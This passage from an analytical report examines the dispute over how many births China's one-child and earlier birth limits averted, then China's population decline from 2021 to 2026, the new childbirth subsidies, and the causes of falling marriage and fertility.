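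These figures count the additional people who would have been alive on the date in question without the birth limits. The number of averted births is somewhat higher, since some of those born would have died by then.

Goodkind regards India's fertility as a ceiling for China's, because Indian adults were much less educated. As a single-country comparison he prefers Vietnam, which has a Confucian heritage, a communist party and market reforms, and which adopted its own two-child limit in the late 1980s. The typical fine was two to seven months' income in Vietnam and two to seven years' income in China. Vietnam's path therefore shows what might have happened in China under a mild two-child limit, while the 16-country path shows what might have happened with no limit.

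All three totals keep growing after 2015, although the limits had ended, because of population momentum. For example, a girl who was not born in 1980 could not have children around 2007. Goodkind separates the births that living women did not have from the births that did not happen because the mothers themselves were never born. On the 16-country path, the second group made up more than half of the yearly total by 2012.

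The mechanism is sound, but it magnifies mistakes. If the imagined TFR for 1980 is too high, the projection contains too many girls in 1980, too many mothers in 2005 and too many grandchildren in 2030. Wang and colleagues accused Goodkind of reaching his largest number, about a billion by 2060, by running the projection longer. For 2005, the year the official claim covered, his tables give 257 million on Vietnam's path and 381 million on the 16 countries' path, both below 400 million.

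### How the one-child era came to account for 400 million

Goodkind went on to divide the 520 million between the 1970s campaign and the one-child era. The calculation has three steps:

1. By 1980 the imagined population on the 16-country path has 1,048 million people and the real one 975 million. The extra 73 million are all children under ten, whose births the 1970s campaign had averted.
2. Project the larger population forward from 1980 with China's actual birth rates. It reaches 1,471 million in 2015, which is 122 million above the real figure. These are the missing children of the 1970s, less deaths, plus the children they would have had.
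3. Attribute the rest, 397 million, to the one-child era.

Most of the estimate comes from the third step, which credits the one-child era with the whole difference in birth rates between China and the 16 countries after 1980, including any part that the rules of the 1970s would have maintained if left in place. Wang and colleagues reran the projection and found that it reproduced the 400 million only if the TFR jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, a one-year rise they called absurd. With a rebound to a little over three children, as Goodkind had described it in his text, they got between 130 and 239 million.

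Their paper was one of three replies that the journal *Demography* printed in 2018. The others were Greenhalgh's *Making Demography Astonishing* (2018) and a paper by Zhao and Zhang, which N-IUSSP's *Breaking down the decline in fertility and births in China* cites. Goodkind answered all three in *If Science Had Come First* (2018). In his *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (2019), he put the rebound at 4.0, the level Taiwan had reached ten years after its own TFR was 5.8.

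He had several reasons to expect a rebound. Women who could not have the children they wanted in their twenties would have tried to have them in their thirties. The break-up of the communes removed the supervisors who had monitored pregnancies and left parents relying on their children in old age. The government also stopped insisting on late marriage in 1980, and young couples hurried to marry.

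How far the TFR could have rebounded depends on how much of the earlier fall came from delayed births. Goodkind cites the demographer Ansley Coale's estimate that later marriage caused at least a third of the fall, or about one child per woman. Recovering all of that would have raised the TFR from 2.7 to about 3.7. Yang and colleagues cite a smaller estimate for postponement, 0.2 to 0.4 children, which would have raised it only to about 3. For the TFR to reach 4.0, a large share of couples would also have had to want, and have, bigger families than in the late 1970s. Some surely did, especially in the countryside. But Goodkind's argument requires the TFR to stay far above its actual level for most of the 1980s, and a burst of delayed births would not have lasted that long.

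Goodkind estimates that fertility between 1981 and 1986 would have been at least 15 percent lower if the government had kept the later marriage ages, and he concludes that earlier marriage masked the effect of the one-child policy. Wang and colleagues reply that officials dropped late marriage because they had adopted the one-child policy and thought the age at marriage no longer mattered. Goodkind gives the same explanation in a footnote. If this is right, the policy itself led to the extra births, and they should be subtracted from the number it prevented.

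If fertility had rebounded to 4.0 births per woman and then followed the 16-country path, the one-child era's share would be between the critics' 239 million and Goodkind's 400 million. Even that figure looks high as an estimate of what the one-child policy added to the rules already in force.

### Vietnam or Thailand

Goodkind's better evidence concerns the 1990s. China's TFR first fell to 1.5 in about 2000, when income per person was $2,880 after adjusting for prices. Thailand's income was more than three times as high when its TFR reached 1.5 in 2009, and Taiwan's was over $27,000 when it reached that level in 2001. When income per person first passed $3,000 in the other Asian countries he examined, the TFR was 1.9 in Vietnam and 2.1 or more in the rest. He concludes that very low fertility came to China two or three decades early, and that without harsh enforcement most mothers would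 have had two children, about half a child more than they did.

Wang and colleagues answer that the countries on his list reached a fertility rate of 1.5 at incomes anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000, so there is no particular income at which a country should be expected to reach it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why China was at the very bottom of the range. Their argument against using income as the measure is stronger. China was poor under Mao, but its people were unusually healthy and literate for their income. Its fertility in 1976 was close to what other countries' experience would predict from girls' secondary schooling and child deaths, which makes China much less of an exception on those measures than on income.

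They also reject Vietnam as a comparison for China. The two countries had similar incomes in the mid-1980s, but by 2015 China's was more than three times Vietnam's, and 56 percent of Chinese lived in cities compared with 34 percent of Vietnamese. From the mid-1980s China's fertility followed Thailand's far more closely, and Thailand never forced anyone to limit births. But Thailand was richer and more urban than China for most of that time, so its low fertility is less surprising. The comparison with Vietnam probably overstates the effect of China's limits in the later years, and the comparison with Thailand probably understates it in the earlier ones.

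The timing partly supports Goodkind. Most of the drop from 2.2 to about 1.5 had happened by the mid-1990s, soon after the 1991 decree that made officials' careers depend on birth quotas and before much of China's economic growth. Zhao and Zhang argued that social and economic change had been the main influence on fertility since the mid-1990s. Both claims can be true, since enforcement could have pushed fertility down in a few years and rising costs and ambitions could then have kept it low.

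### A comparison chosen by computer

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to take the choice of countries out of human hands. Their technique, the synthetic control method, works like this:

1. Collect data on fertility, income, schooling, life expectancy, mothers' age and the ratio of boys to girls among small children, for China and 63 other countries.
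2. Let a computer find the weighted average of the other countries that most resembles China before a policy began.
3. Follow the same weighted average afterwards, and treat the gap between it and China as the effect of the policy.
4. Repeat the exercise for countries that had no such policy, to see how large a gap can arise by chance.

The computer-selected mixture for the 1970s campaign was mainly India (37 percent), Jordan (21), Thailand (15) and Ireland (10). China's fertility fell well below that of the mixture, and Gietel-Basten and colleagues estimate that the campaign had reduced the population by 85 million by the end of the decade, with a range of 60 to 94 million. For the one-child policy, the mixture was 75 percent South Korea and 16 percent Thailand, and the gap between its fertility and China's was no larger than chance could produce. Taken literally, the result implies that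 China would have had 70 million fewer people in 2015 without the one-child policy.

Goodkind objected that people had still chosen the data available to the computer. Missing data removed 123 countries with an average TFR of 4.71, leaving a richer group that averaged 3.60. The averages that Gietel-Basten and colleagues published support his objection, since their synthetic China had about 2.7 times the income per person of the real one between 1973 and 1979. South Korea was then going through one of the fastest economic and demographic changes in the world, so a comparison made up mostly of South Korea gives a very low benchmark for China's fertility after 1980. The mix of countries is also unstable. When Gietel-Basten and colleagues tested the years after 1991, South Korea dropped out and Greece made up 68 percent.

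Goodkind also objects that Gietel-Basten and colleagues did not calculate the overall effect of the limits. They used a mixture of India, Jordan and Thailand to represent a China without any limits, but their main graph cuts this line off in 1979, and they estimated the number of averted people only up to then. A graph in their appendix continues the line, and from it Goodkind judges by eye that the limits had lowered China's population by at least 700 million by 2019. The same method and data therefore give 85 million for the effect of the 1970s campaign by 1979 and at least 700 million for the effect of all the limits by 2019.

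The finding of no significant effect is therefore weaker than it sounds. It shows that China's fertility after 1980 was no lower than that of a country developing like South Korea. China developed in a similar way, but about two decades later.

### Evidence from inside China

Comparing Chinese provinces with one another avoids the need to find a similar foreign country. Provinces set up their Family Planning Leading Groups, which ran the 1970s campaign, in different years between 1969 and 1975. If fertility fell faster in provinces that already had a group than in those still without one, the difference measures the groups' effect. Chen and Huang (2020) used these dates and attributed about half of the decade's decline to the campaign. Babiarz and colleagues (2026) put its effect at 0.95 children per woman, or around 30 percent. Both results are in the review by Guo and colleagues.

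These shares allow a rough test of Goodkind's counterfactual paths for China. The TFR fell by about 3.1 between 1970 and 1978, to 2.7. Without the campaign, it would have been about 4.3 in 1978 on Chen and Huang's estimate and 3.7 on that of Babiarz and colleagues. Goodkind's paths put it at about 4.5 if based on Vietnam, 4.8 if based on the 16 countries and 5.3 if based on India. Chen and Huang's estimate is close to the Vietnamese path, and that of Babiarz and colleagues is below all three. If either estimate is right, the 16-country path overstates fertility from its first decade, so its figure of 520 million is too high, and the error grows through population momentum.

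Provincial comparisons may understate the effect because they miss any effect the campaign had everywhere at once, and any that spread from people under the rules to people outside them. Rossi and Xiao (2024), also in the review, found that ethnic minorities who were exempt from the campaign also reduced their fertility, especially those culturally close to the Han majority. But the comparisons could also overstate the effect, because couples in provinces that organized early may have been readier for smaller families.

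The local evidence for the one-child era is more limited, and it points to a moderate effect. Goodkind cites two studies in which parents living where fines were twice as high had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. The economists who attribute close to half of the 1990s decline to the "one-vote veto" on officials' promotions imply a similar effect of about a third of a child per woman, since the TFR fell by about 0.65 in that decade in Goodkind's series. Neither result measures the effect of the whole policy, because places with low fines and lax officials also had birth limits. Still, a third of a child is well above Gietel-Basten and colleagues' estimate of zero and somewhat below Goodkind's estimate of half a child.

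### The dispute over Yicheng

From the mid-1980s, Yicheng county in Shanxi tried Liang Zhongtang's two-child plan, which made it the closest thing to an experiment on the one-child rule. Some researchers found that fertility there was no higher than in neighbouring counties and concluded that the one-child rule was unnecessary.

Goodkind disputes this, citing work by Yan Wei and Li Zhang, who interviewed people in the county and the official who had asked for the experiment. They found that Yicheng enforced its two-child limit with a good deal of coercion. Its birth rate had also been well below the Shanxi average since the 1940s, long before any limits, so a low rate under the two-child limit doesn't show that a looser rule keeps births low. The relevant evidence is the change relative to the provincial average, and by their figures Yicheng's rate rose above that average after 2000.

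Wang and colleagues distrust Yicheng's birth figures. The county's birth rates don't match the censuses, and they show no trace of the famine after the Great Leap Forward, even though that famine cut births drastically across China. This is a serious fault in the early part of the series, which is the basis for the claim of a long tradition of small families. It is weaker evidence of errors after 2000. Two of the four critics had also written in 2015, with Whyte, that they substantially agreed with Wei and Zhang's conclusions about Yicheng.

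Because of the coercion, Yicheng can't show what Chinese couples would have done if the state had left them alone. But the government's alternative in 1980 was a compulsory two-child limit, which is what Yicheng had. According to Wang and colleagues, fertility declined more smoothly there, and without the sharp rise in the ratio of boys to girls that the one-child rule brought elsewhere. This is useful evidence about the choice the government actually faced in 1980, though it comes from only one county.

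### Harm without averted births

Goodkind asked how a policy with no significant effect on births could have done all the damage its critics describe. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions. Wang and colleagues had already argued that a policy can have a small effect on total births and still do great harm to individuals. Sterilizing a woman without her consent injures her even if she would have had no more children, in which case it does not lower the number of births. Parents whose only child died suffered from the rule even if most of their neighbours would have stopped at one child without it.

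Goodkind also suggested that reformers might have ended the policy sooner by accepting the 400 million figure and arguing that the limits had worked so well that China no longer needed them. His critics thought this naive, because officials had used the same figure to warn of a population explosion if the limits ended. The critics were probably right about how the commission would have responded, since in the 2000s it treated every low count as evidence of hidden children.

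### What the missing rebound shows

After 2015 births rose briefly and then fell well below their earlier level. Gietel-Basten and colleagues say they would expect this weak response if the limits had never lowered fertility much. In surveys from around 2008, most parents in Jiangsu and Shanghai who were allowed two children said they intended to have one, mainly for economic reasons. Even before the government lifted the limits, they no longer constrained couples like these.

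Goodkind accepts the survey results but interprets them differently. In his view, the quotas held fertility down after 1991, and two decades of heavy fines then led couples to want only as many children as the quotas allowed. Parents who say that a second child costs too much may be describing their wishes accurately without knowing where those wishes came from. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* presents the same idea as a question, whether the policy created a "low-fertility trap" in which people who grew up in small families want small families themselves.

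Both accounts imply that births would not rebound, so the lack of a rebound doesn't show which is right. It does rule out the commission's earlier belief that the limits were suppressing a large unmet demand for children. But it is evidence only about the limits' effect in 2015, and they could have lowered fertility a great deal in 1992 even if they had almost no effect by 2015.

Goodkind also attributes the weak response to how few young couples still faced a one-child limit by 2013. If 70 percent of young urban adults were only children, as he supposes, then neither partner was an only child in about a tenth of urban couples (0.3 × 0.3), and only those couples were still limited to one child. In the countryside he supposes 20 percent, which means neither partner was an only child in 64 percent of couples. About half of these had a daughter first and were already exempt, so about a third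 of rural couples were still limited. On average the rules already allowed about 1.8 children per couple, so raising the limit to 2 could not change much. This argument is hard to reconcile with the official count of 91 million newly eligible couples, or with the nearly 50 million eligible women who were under 40. Many couples gained the right to a second child in 2016, and most of them did not have one.

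Chinese populations that never lived under the limits provide better evidence. Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and Singapore all have very low fertility, and by 2014 the TFR of ethnic Chinese in Malaysia was 1.4. Chinese families evidently can come to want few children without the state punishing them for having more. This weakens the claim that the policy was necessary to produce small families on the mainland, but the policy may still have produced them sooner, at a lower income and with a stronger preference for having exactly one child.

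Both camps predicted the immediate effect of relaxing the limits better than the commission did. Whyte and colleagues expected the 2013 relaxation to have a minor effect, and Goodkind wrote in 2017 that the TFR was unlikely to rise much above 1.6 under a two-child limit. Goodkind was less accurate about later fertility. He projected a TFR of 1.65 in 2020 and a constant 1.5 from 2025 to 2060, but the actual rate was 1.3 in 2020 and 1.0 by 2023.

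## The population shrinks years before the forecast date, 2021 to 2026

China had 1,412.6 million people at the end of 2021 and has had fewer at the end of every year since. The State Council's plan had put the peak around 2030, so the decline started about eight years early. By the end of 2025 the population was 7.7 million below its peak.

### Births and deaths

The table gives the official figures in millions. The births come from an August 2026 health commission bulletin reported by Global Times. The latest population total comes from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). NLI Research Institute (2024) gives the deaths for 2023 and the increase over 2022, and The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* gives the deaths for 2024 and 2025.

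| Year | Births | Deaths | Births minus deaths | Population at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.62 | 10.14 | +0.48 | 1,412.60 |
| 2022 | 9.56 | 10.41 | −0.85 | 1,411.75 |
| 2023 | 9.02 | 11.10 | −2.08 | 1,409.67 |
| 2024 | 9.54 | 10.93 | −1.39 | 1,408.28 |
| 2025 | 7.92 | 11.31 | −3.39 | 1,404.89 |

Births fell by a quarter from 2021 to 2025. Deaths also rose, which accounts for nearly a third of the change from a small surplus of births over deaths to a large deficit. In 2023, just after the government had lifted its pandemic controls, deaths rose by 690,000, more than the 540,000 fall in births. Apart from the pandemic's effect, forecasters could easily have foreseen the rise in deaths, because everyone over 60 in 2025 was already past 50 when the State Council published its plan.

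China's age structure is changing faster than its total population. *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that the number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, while the number over 60 rose by 13 million.

Some provinces are still growing. Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) lists seven where births exceeded deaths, most of them in the west. The largest is Guangdong, a southern manufacturing province that had 1.003 million births, about one in eight of the national total. An adviser to its government credits a younger population, family traditions and policy support. The younger population probably matters most, since Guangdong attracts young workers from other provinces and would have a high crude birth rate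 even if its couples had small families. In Jiangsu, another rich coastal province, deaths exceeded births by 307,000, according to *中国人口往何处去？* (2026), a yearly population report by the brokerage Zhongtai Securities.

The population's exact size is less certain than its decline. The National Bureau of Statistics of China estimates in its *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) that the survey missed 0.72 percent of people, and it adds them to the total. That adjustment is about 10 million people, more than the loss since 2021. But the decline doesn't depend on the adjustment, because deaths exceeded births by 3.4 million in 2025 and migration is too small to make up the difference.

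Yi thinks there were even fewer births. In a post on X, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China's population shrinks for fourth consecutive year, intensifying fears about future*, he said that applying the official birth rates to his own estimate of the number of women would give only 7.39 million births in 2025. He is disputing how many young women China has and did not count births separately. Parents, at least, have little reason to hide a child now that the government pays them for having one, though local officials may have a reason to report too many births.

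### Estimates of the TFR

The last official TFR is 1.3, for 2020, according to the National Herald's *China's population shrinks for fourth year as births fall 17 pc*. Only estimates are available for later years. The World Bank series on FRED runs to 2023, and GeoRank, a website that copies UN figures, lists the UN's projections for 2024 and 2025. The Conversation's *China's population shrinks again and could more than halve* and MERICS, a German research institute on China, give slightly higher figures for 2022.

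The main estimates for 2025 come from three long-standing critics of the birth limits. Caixin Global reports Huang Wenzheng's estimate, Yi posted his on X, and Liang Jianzhang published his in October 2026 in *中国如何维持800万的出生人口？*, an article on how China could keep births at 8 million a year.

| Year | World Bank and UN series | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.24 | 1.3 (statistics bureau), 1.28 (The Conversation) |
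| 2021 | 1.12 | – |
| 2022 | 1.03 | 1.08 (The Conversation), 1.09 (MERICS) |
| 2023 | 1.00 | About 1 (The Conversation) |
| 2024 | 1.01, projected | 1.1 (Huang) |
| 2025 | 1.02, projected | 0.96 (Huang), 0.97–0.98 (Yi), about 0.98 (Liang Jianzhang) |

Estimates of fertility in 2025 range from 0.93 to 0.98 children per woman. This range is narrower than in the 1990s, when estimates for the same year could differ by half a child. Demographers now mostly accept the number of births but disagree about how many women there are at each age.

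### The Dragon year and the fall that followed

Births rose by 520,000 in 2024, the only increase since 2016. Caixin Global attributes the rise to the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider the luckiest year for a birth, and to some couples having children they had put off during the pandemic. The statistics bureau had already named this delay as one cause of the low number of births in 2023.

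Couples registered 7.7 million marriages in 2023, when they could hold postponed weddings again, but only 6.1 million in 2024, a record low. In February 2025, BOFIT (2025) predicted fewer births that year because of this drop, adding that the Year of the Snake was less auspicious. Births fell by 1.62 million, or 17 percent, in 2025. According to Caixin Global, this was worse than even the pessimistic forecasts.

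The drop in the number of potential mothers explains only a small part of a fall that large. Liang Jianzhang calculated from the 2020 census that the number of women aged 20 to 39 fell by 7.7 percent over the five years to 2025, or about 1.6 percent a year. Lower birth rates account for nearly all of the rest.

But the 17 percent drop exaggerates the trend, because part of it is a tempo effect that counts twice. If couples who wanted a Dragon baby brought 300,000 births forward from 2025 to 2024, the first year would gain 300,000 births and the second would lose 300,000, making the drop between them 600,000 larger. Averaging the two years cancels this shift and gives 8.73 million births, 3 percent below 2023. The average probably understates the decline slightly, since some of the births in 2024 had been postponed during the pandemic rather than brought forward from 2025.

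The UN's 2024 projection shows the same pattern. BOFIT notes that the projection put births in 2025 at 8.7 million, about 780,000 too many. Roughly half of the error arose because the UN assumed a TFR of 1.02, when the actual rate was about 0.97. The other half arose because the UN assumed more women than the Chinese estimates do. But the UN's rate for 2024 was too low, and its average for 2024 and 2025, about 1.02, was very close to the average of Huang's estimates, 1.03.

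Chinese forecasters also had to revise their models. Zhongtai Securities found that its previous model had overestimated births and underestimated gains in life expectancy. Its new central scenario holds the TFR at 1.05, still above every figure for 2025 in the table. According to Yi, the government had expected births to rebound after its new measures.

These errors are all much smaller than the 2016 projection's. Yi gives that projection's TFR for 2025 as 1.73, almost exactly what its 14.33 million projected births imply.

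### From birth limits to subsidies

The leadership announced the three-child policy on 31 May 2021, soon after the census had shown only 12 million births in 2020. In late June the State Council abolished the fines for extra births. As late as 2020, some couples had paid fines of 130,000 yuan for having a third child. In August the legislature wrote both changes into law. The law kept the limit of three children, but the central government no longer punished anyone for exceeding it. In January 2023 Sichuan province dropped the limit.

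The three-child policy did not produce even the brief rise in births that followed the two-child policy. The health commission reported that third children made up 15 percent of births in 2022, half a percentage point more than the year before. Because total births fell, the number of third children fell too, from about 1.54 million to 1.43 million. The policy may have prevented a slightly larger drop. It could hardly have done much more, since only couples with two children can have a third, and most couples who were allowed a second child had not had one.

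For the next four years most of the cash came from local governments. *Pronatalist Pivot* (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, traced national and local measures from 2015 to 2025 and found big differences in what places offered and could afford. BOFIT mentions regions that gave newlyweds money, shopping coupons or longer honeymoon leave. MERICS describes some regional measures as coercive and reports open criticism from women online.

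Atkinson and colleagues conclude that these policies failed to reverse the decline, which is true of the national total. They did not estimate the effect of any single measure, so their work can't show whether births would have fallen further without it. A rise in births in a city with generous payments would not be enough to show that the payments worked, because births rose across the country in 2024. A fair test would compare that city with similar cities that paid nothing, and check that couples from elsewhere had not registered their babies there to get the payments.

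The central government took over part of the cost in July 2025, paying 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. It also waived fees for the last year of public preschool from that autumn. Nursery places rose by 16 percent in 2025 to 6.66 million, according to *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), a report by the business newspaper Yicai on the health commission's bulletin. That is about one place for every four children born in the previous three years. In March 2026 Yicai also reported that the government hoped to make childbirth almost free by the end of the year.

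Bloomberg's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) reports that China began charging 13 percent value-added tax on contraceptives, including condoms and pills, on 1 January 2026. The tax seems unlikely to change many couples' plans, because it is tiny compared with the cost of raising a child. It does reverse the priorities of a state that pressed contraception on its citizens for decades.

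### How large the subsidy is

A child who qualifies for all three years receives 10,800 yuan, about 11 percent of China's yearly GDP per person. Liang Jianzhang compares the payments in other East Asian economies in the same way:

| Place | Total per child | Share of yearly GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10,800 yuan | 11% |
| Hong Kong, first child | 60,000 Hong Kong dollars | 14% |
| Japan, first or second child | 2.34 million yen | 46% |
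| Singapore | Up to 62,000 Singapore dollars | 48% |
| South Korea | 29.6 million won | 58% |
| Taiwan, passed in July 2026 but not yet paid | 1.14 million Taiwan dollars | 91% |

He Yafu told Bloomberg that China's payment was too small to raise births much. Liang Jianzhang agrees, and thinks 54,000 yuan per child would bring the TFR to about 1.1 and roughly 100,000 yuan would bring it to 1.3. Liang wants at least 200,000 yuan per child for a large recovery. With 10 million births a year, that would cost 2 trillion yuan, or 1.4 percent of GDP, slightly less than China's tax refunds to exporters.

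Liang Jianzhang's best evidence is South Korea, which raised its payments in January 2024. Its TFR rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, and he expects 0.90 for 2026. But Yicai reports that Korean marriages have also been rising since 2024, and some of those couples would have married and had children without the extra money. Japan pays almost as much relative to income, and its TFR fell from 1.45 in 2015 to 1.15 in 2024, although its payments had increased too recently to have much effect by then. Liang may be right that China pays too little, but two countries with such different results are a weak basis for estimating how many births a given sum would produce.

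### Too early to judge the subsidy

By July 2026 that year's payments had reached 25.16 million people, according to Yicai. China had 26.5 million births from 2023 to 2025, so the subsidy was already reaching most families with a small child. In September the health minister, Lei Haichao, said that more than 30 million families had benefited since the subsidy began (China Daily's *Health minister* (2026)). If every recipient in the July figure gets the full amount, the subsidy costs about 90 billion yuan a year.

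These figures show that the government can deliver the money, but not that the money leads to births. Most of it has gone to parents who already had or were expecting their child when they learned about the subsidy.

The 7.92 million births of 2025 cannot show whether the subsidy works, because a couple who decided to have a child on hearing of it in late July 2025 would have had the baby in April 2026 at the earliest. Several reports on the 2025 figures, including BOFIT's, noted that the new measures had not yet raised births, but there had hardly been time for them to do so. The first yearly total that could show an effect is the one for 2026, which the statistics bureau will probably publish in January 2027.

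Even that total will be hard to interpret. Couples registered 6.765 million marriages in 2025, up 10.8 percent, after the government let them register anywhere in the country instead of only in one partner's home district. More marriages in one year usually mean more first births in the next, so births could rise in 2026 even if the subsidy has no effect. The subsidy also began everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare provinces that have it with provinces that don't.

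### Births at eight million a year

Liang Jianzhang expects the TFR in 2026 to be close to its 2025 level. With about 2.5 percent fewer women aged 20 to 39, that would mean around 7.7 million births. Judging by the marriage figures, this estimate may be slightly too low for 2026, but the outlook for 2027 is less encouraging. Marriage registrations fell by about 7.5 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026).

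Officials now talk of stabilising births rather than of a rebound. Lei said in September that births had held at about 8 million a year, but only 2025 was close to that number, and 2024 had 1.6 million more births than 2025. On 23 October the State Council called for more support for families to stabilise births, and named taxation, housing, social security and education among the policies to adjust. Reuters' account of the meeting includes no birth target or new funding.

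Birth rates would have to rise to keep the number of births level. The 2025 TFR of 1.0 gives about 8 million births. Liang Jianzhang calculates that the number of women aged 20 to 39 will fall from 173 million to 152 million by 2030. The TFR would have to be about 1.12, some 15 percent higher than in 2025, for there to be 8 million births that year.

He thinks it will fall instead unless the government pays much more. China's TFR in 2025 was the same as South Korea's in 2018, so he projects that it will follow the Korean path from there, to 0.92 in 2027 and 0.78 in 2030. With fewer women as well, that would mean about 5.5 million births in 2030. His method relies on one country's worst years, which included the pandemic, and he uses the result to argue for subsidies he has long wanted. Local planners have made much less plausible assumptions in the other direction. CFR's *China's population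 decline continues* cites a 2022 plan from the east-coast city of Wenzhou in which the TFR recovers to about 1.35 by 2035.

The total population over the next few years is easier to predict than births. Zhongtai Securities expects it to drop below 1.4 billion within two years. At 2025's rate of decline, that would happen in the first half of 2027. Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now* projects a loss of nearly 60 million people over a decade, an average of almost 6 million a year, compared with 3.4 million in 2025.

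## Why fertility kept falling after the limits ended

### Splitting the fall in births

Births in China fell 58 percent, from 18.83 million in 2016 to 7.92 million in 2025. The 2016 number is the revised figure in Caixin's *After Years of Sharp Decline, Will China's Birth Rate Rebound?* (2023). Births can fall because there are fewer women of childbearing age, because fewer of them are married, or because married couples have fewer children. Few Chinese women have children outside marriage, so these three changes account for nearly the whole fall.

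*A decomposition study on the factors influencing China's total fertility rate changes* (2024) attributes 90 percent of the decline in the total fertility rate (TFR) between 1990 and 2020 to the falling share of women who were married and 22 percent to women staying longer in education. Births within marriage, which had been pushing the TFR up since 2000, offset 12 percent. In *Declining Number of Births in China*, Chen and Liu (2021) break down the fall in the number of births rather than in the TFR. They conclude that the shrinking number of women of childbearing age was the leading factor and that later marriage made the fall steeper.

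Both decompositions stop before the TFR reached 1.0, so the years since need a rough calculation. Dividing births by the TFR gives the average number of women at each childbearing age, which was about 9.8 million in 2017 (17.65 million births and a TFR of 1.80) and 8.2 million in 2025 (7.92 million births and a TFR of 0.97). The number of women fell by 17 percent and the TFR by 46 percent. On a logarithmic scale, where the two changes add up, the smaller number of women accounts for just under a quarter of the fall in births.

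The decline in the number of women explains a larger share of the fall in births if only women aged 20 to 34 are counted. A health commission official told China Daily that this group shrank by an average of 3.4 million a year from 2016 to 2020 and by 4.73 million in 2021. Yi puts it at 105 million in 2025. If it shrank by about 4 million a year from 2022 to 2025, it fell by 23 percent from 2017 to 2025, which would account for about a third of the fall in births.

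The rest comes from a fall in birth rates. The table splits this fall roughly between changes in marriage and changes in births within marriage, using the UN's total fertility rates of 1.24 for 2020 and 1.00 for 2023. It assumes that the fall in the married share among women aged 25 to 29, from 67 to 57 percent, is typical of all ages.

| 2020 to 2023 | Change | Share of the fall in births |
|---|---|---|
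| Women at each childbearing age | −7% | 25% |
| Share of women who are married | −15% | 56% |
| Births per married woman | −5% | 19% |
| Births | −25% | 100% |

The split depends a good deal on the assumed fall in the married share. If that share fell by only 10 percent across all ages, marriage accounts for 37 percent of the overall decline and births within marriage for 38 percent. Births within marriage also mattered more before 2020, when the backlog of second births was running out. Between 2017 and 2019 second births fell by about 1.4 million and first births by 1.2 million.

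### Later and fewer marriages

In 2000, 9 percent of women aged 25 to 29 were unmarried. Yi puts the share at 33 percent in 2020 and 43 percent in 2023. Women's average age at first marriage rose from 23.3 in 2000 to almost 28 in 2020, according to *中国婚姻家庭报告 2023版*, a report on marriage and the family by Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023). The number of people marrying for the first time fell from 23.86 million in 2013 to 11.58 million in 2021.

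A woman who marries at 30 has less time for a second child than one who marries at 23, and some women who delay marriage never marry. The number of marriages also predicts births well. *Why China's Marriage Crisis Matters* (Yi, April 2025) used the previous year's drop of about a fifth in marriages to forecast 7.3 to 7.8 million births for 2025. The actual total was slightly higher.

The decline in marriage is not necessarily an independent cause of the fall in births. Where nearly all births take place within marriage, many couples marry because they want a child, and those who don't want one may not marry. A decomposition would then attribute the births they didn't have to the decline in marriage, even though the reason was that they didn't want children.

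Rossi and Xiao (2025), in *Left over or opting out?*, looked for the reasons behind the fall in marriage. A single person's chance of marrying in a given year halved between 1999 and 2019. A fall in marriages between, say, men and women with little schooling may mean that marriage has become less attractive to them, or only that there are fewer such people. To tell these apart, Rossi and Xiao calculate a value of marriage for each pairing:

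*value = ln(marriages ÷ √(men left single × women left single))*

If 100,000 couples marry and 400,000 men and 900,000 women stay single, the fraction is 100,000 divided by 600,000 (the geometric mean of the two single groups), or a sixth. If all the numbers halve, the fraction is still a sixth, and marriage is worth as much as before. If only marriages halve, it falls to a twelfth, which means marriage is worth less. Rossi and Xiao estimated these values for 1999, held them fixed, and simulated the marriage market year by year to 2019, using the actual numbers of young men and women entering it. The part of the decline that the simulation reproduces comes from changes in the population, and the rest comes from a lower value of marriage.

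| Share of the fall in the chance of marrying | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 45% | 55% |
| Fewer women per man | 13% | About −7% |
| Lower value of marriage | 41% | 52% |

About two-thirds of the education effect comes from the general rise in schooling, since educated people marry later. The other third comes from a mismatch in schooling between men and women, because educated women have traditionally not married less-educated men. Yi reports that by 2022 new undergraduates included only 59 men for every 100 women.

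The value of marriage fell most, by 56 percent, for couples in which both partners had little schooling, and did not fall at all for less-educated men with more-educated women. These results do not fit the common view that graduate women are turning against marriage. In cities, though, the lower value of marriage explains more of the decline than in the countryside, especially for women.

Rossi and Xiao call their method descriptive. It can't show why marriage lost value, because expensive housing, new attitudes and worse jobs would all show up as the same unexplained remainder. Their data also end in 2019, before the fastest rise in the unmarried share.

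### The shortage of women

The 2020 census counted about 35 million more men than women, largely because of sex-selective abortion. The surplus is a serious problem for men looking for wives, but it explains little of the fall in births. It makes it easier for women to find husbands, which is why the women's figure in the table is negative.

The shortage of girls reduces the number of mothers, but the 7.3 million missing from the 1980 to 2000 birth cohorts equal only 3 or 4 percent of the roughly 210 million girls in them.

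Unmarried men and unmarried women also tend to live in different places. VoxChina's *Sex and the City*, an article on research by Fang and colleagues, describes single, highly educated women gathering in large cities while unmarried men accumulate in poorer regions. The article concludes that marriage subsidies have little effect because they do not bring the two groups together. Rossi and Xiao report broad agreement that the marriage squeeze on men will peak in the 2040s and 2050s.

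### Housing, schooling and childcare

The statistics bureau names the rising cost of raising and educating children as one cause of falling births, according to NLI Research Institute. The best evidence concerns housing. In 2016 China's biggest cities restricted house purchases to cool their markets. Investors bought in nearby unrestricted cities instead, driving up prices there for reasons unrelated to local families' plans. *The Effect of House Prices on Fertility* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) found that birth rates in those nearby cities then fell significantly, mainly among rural people.

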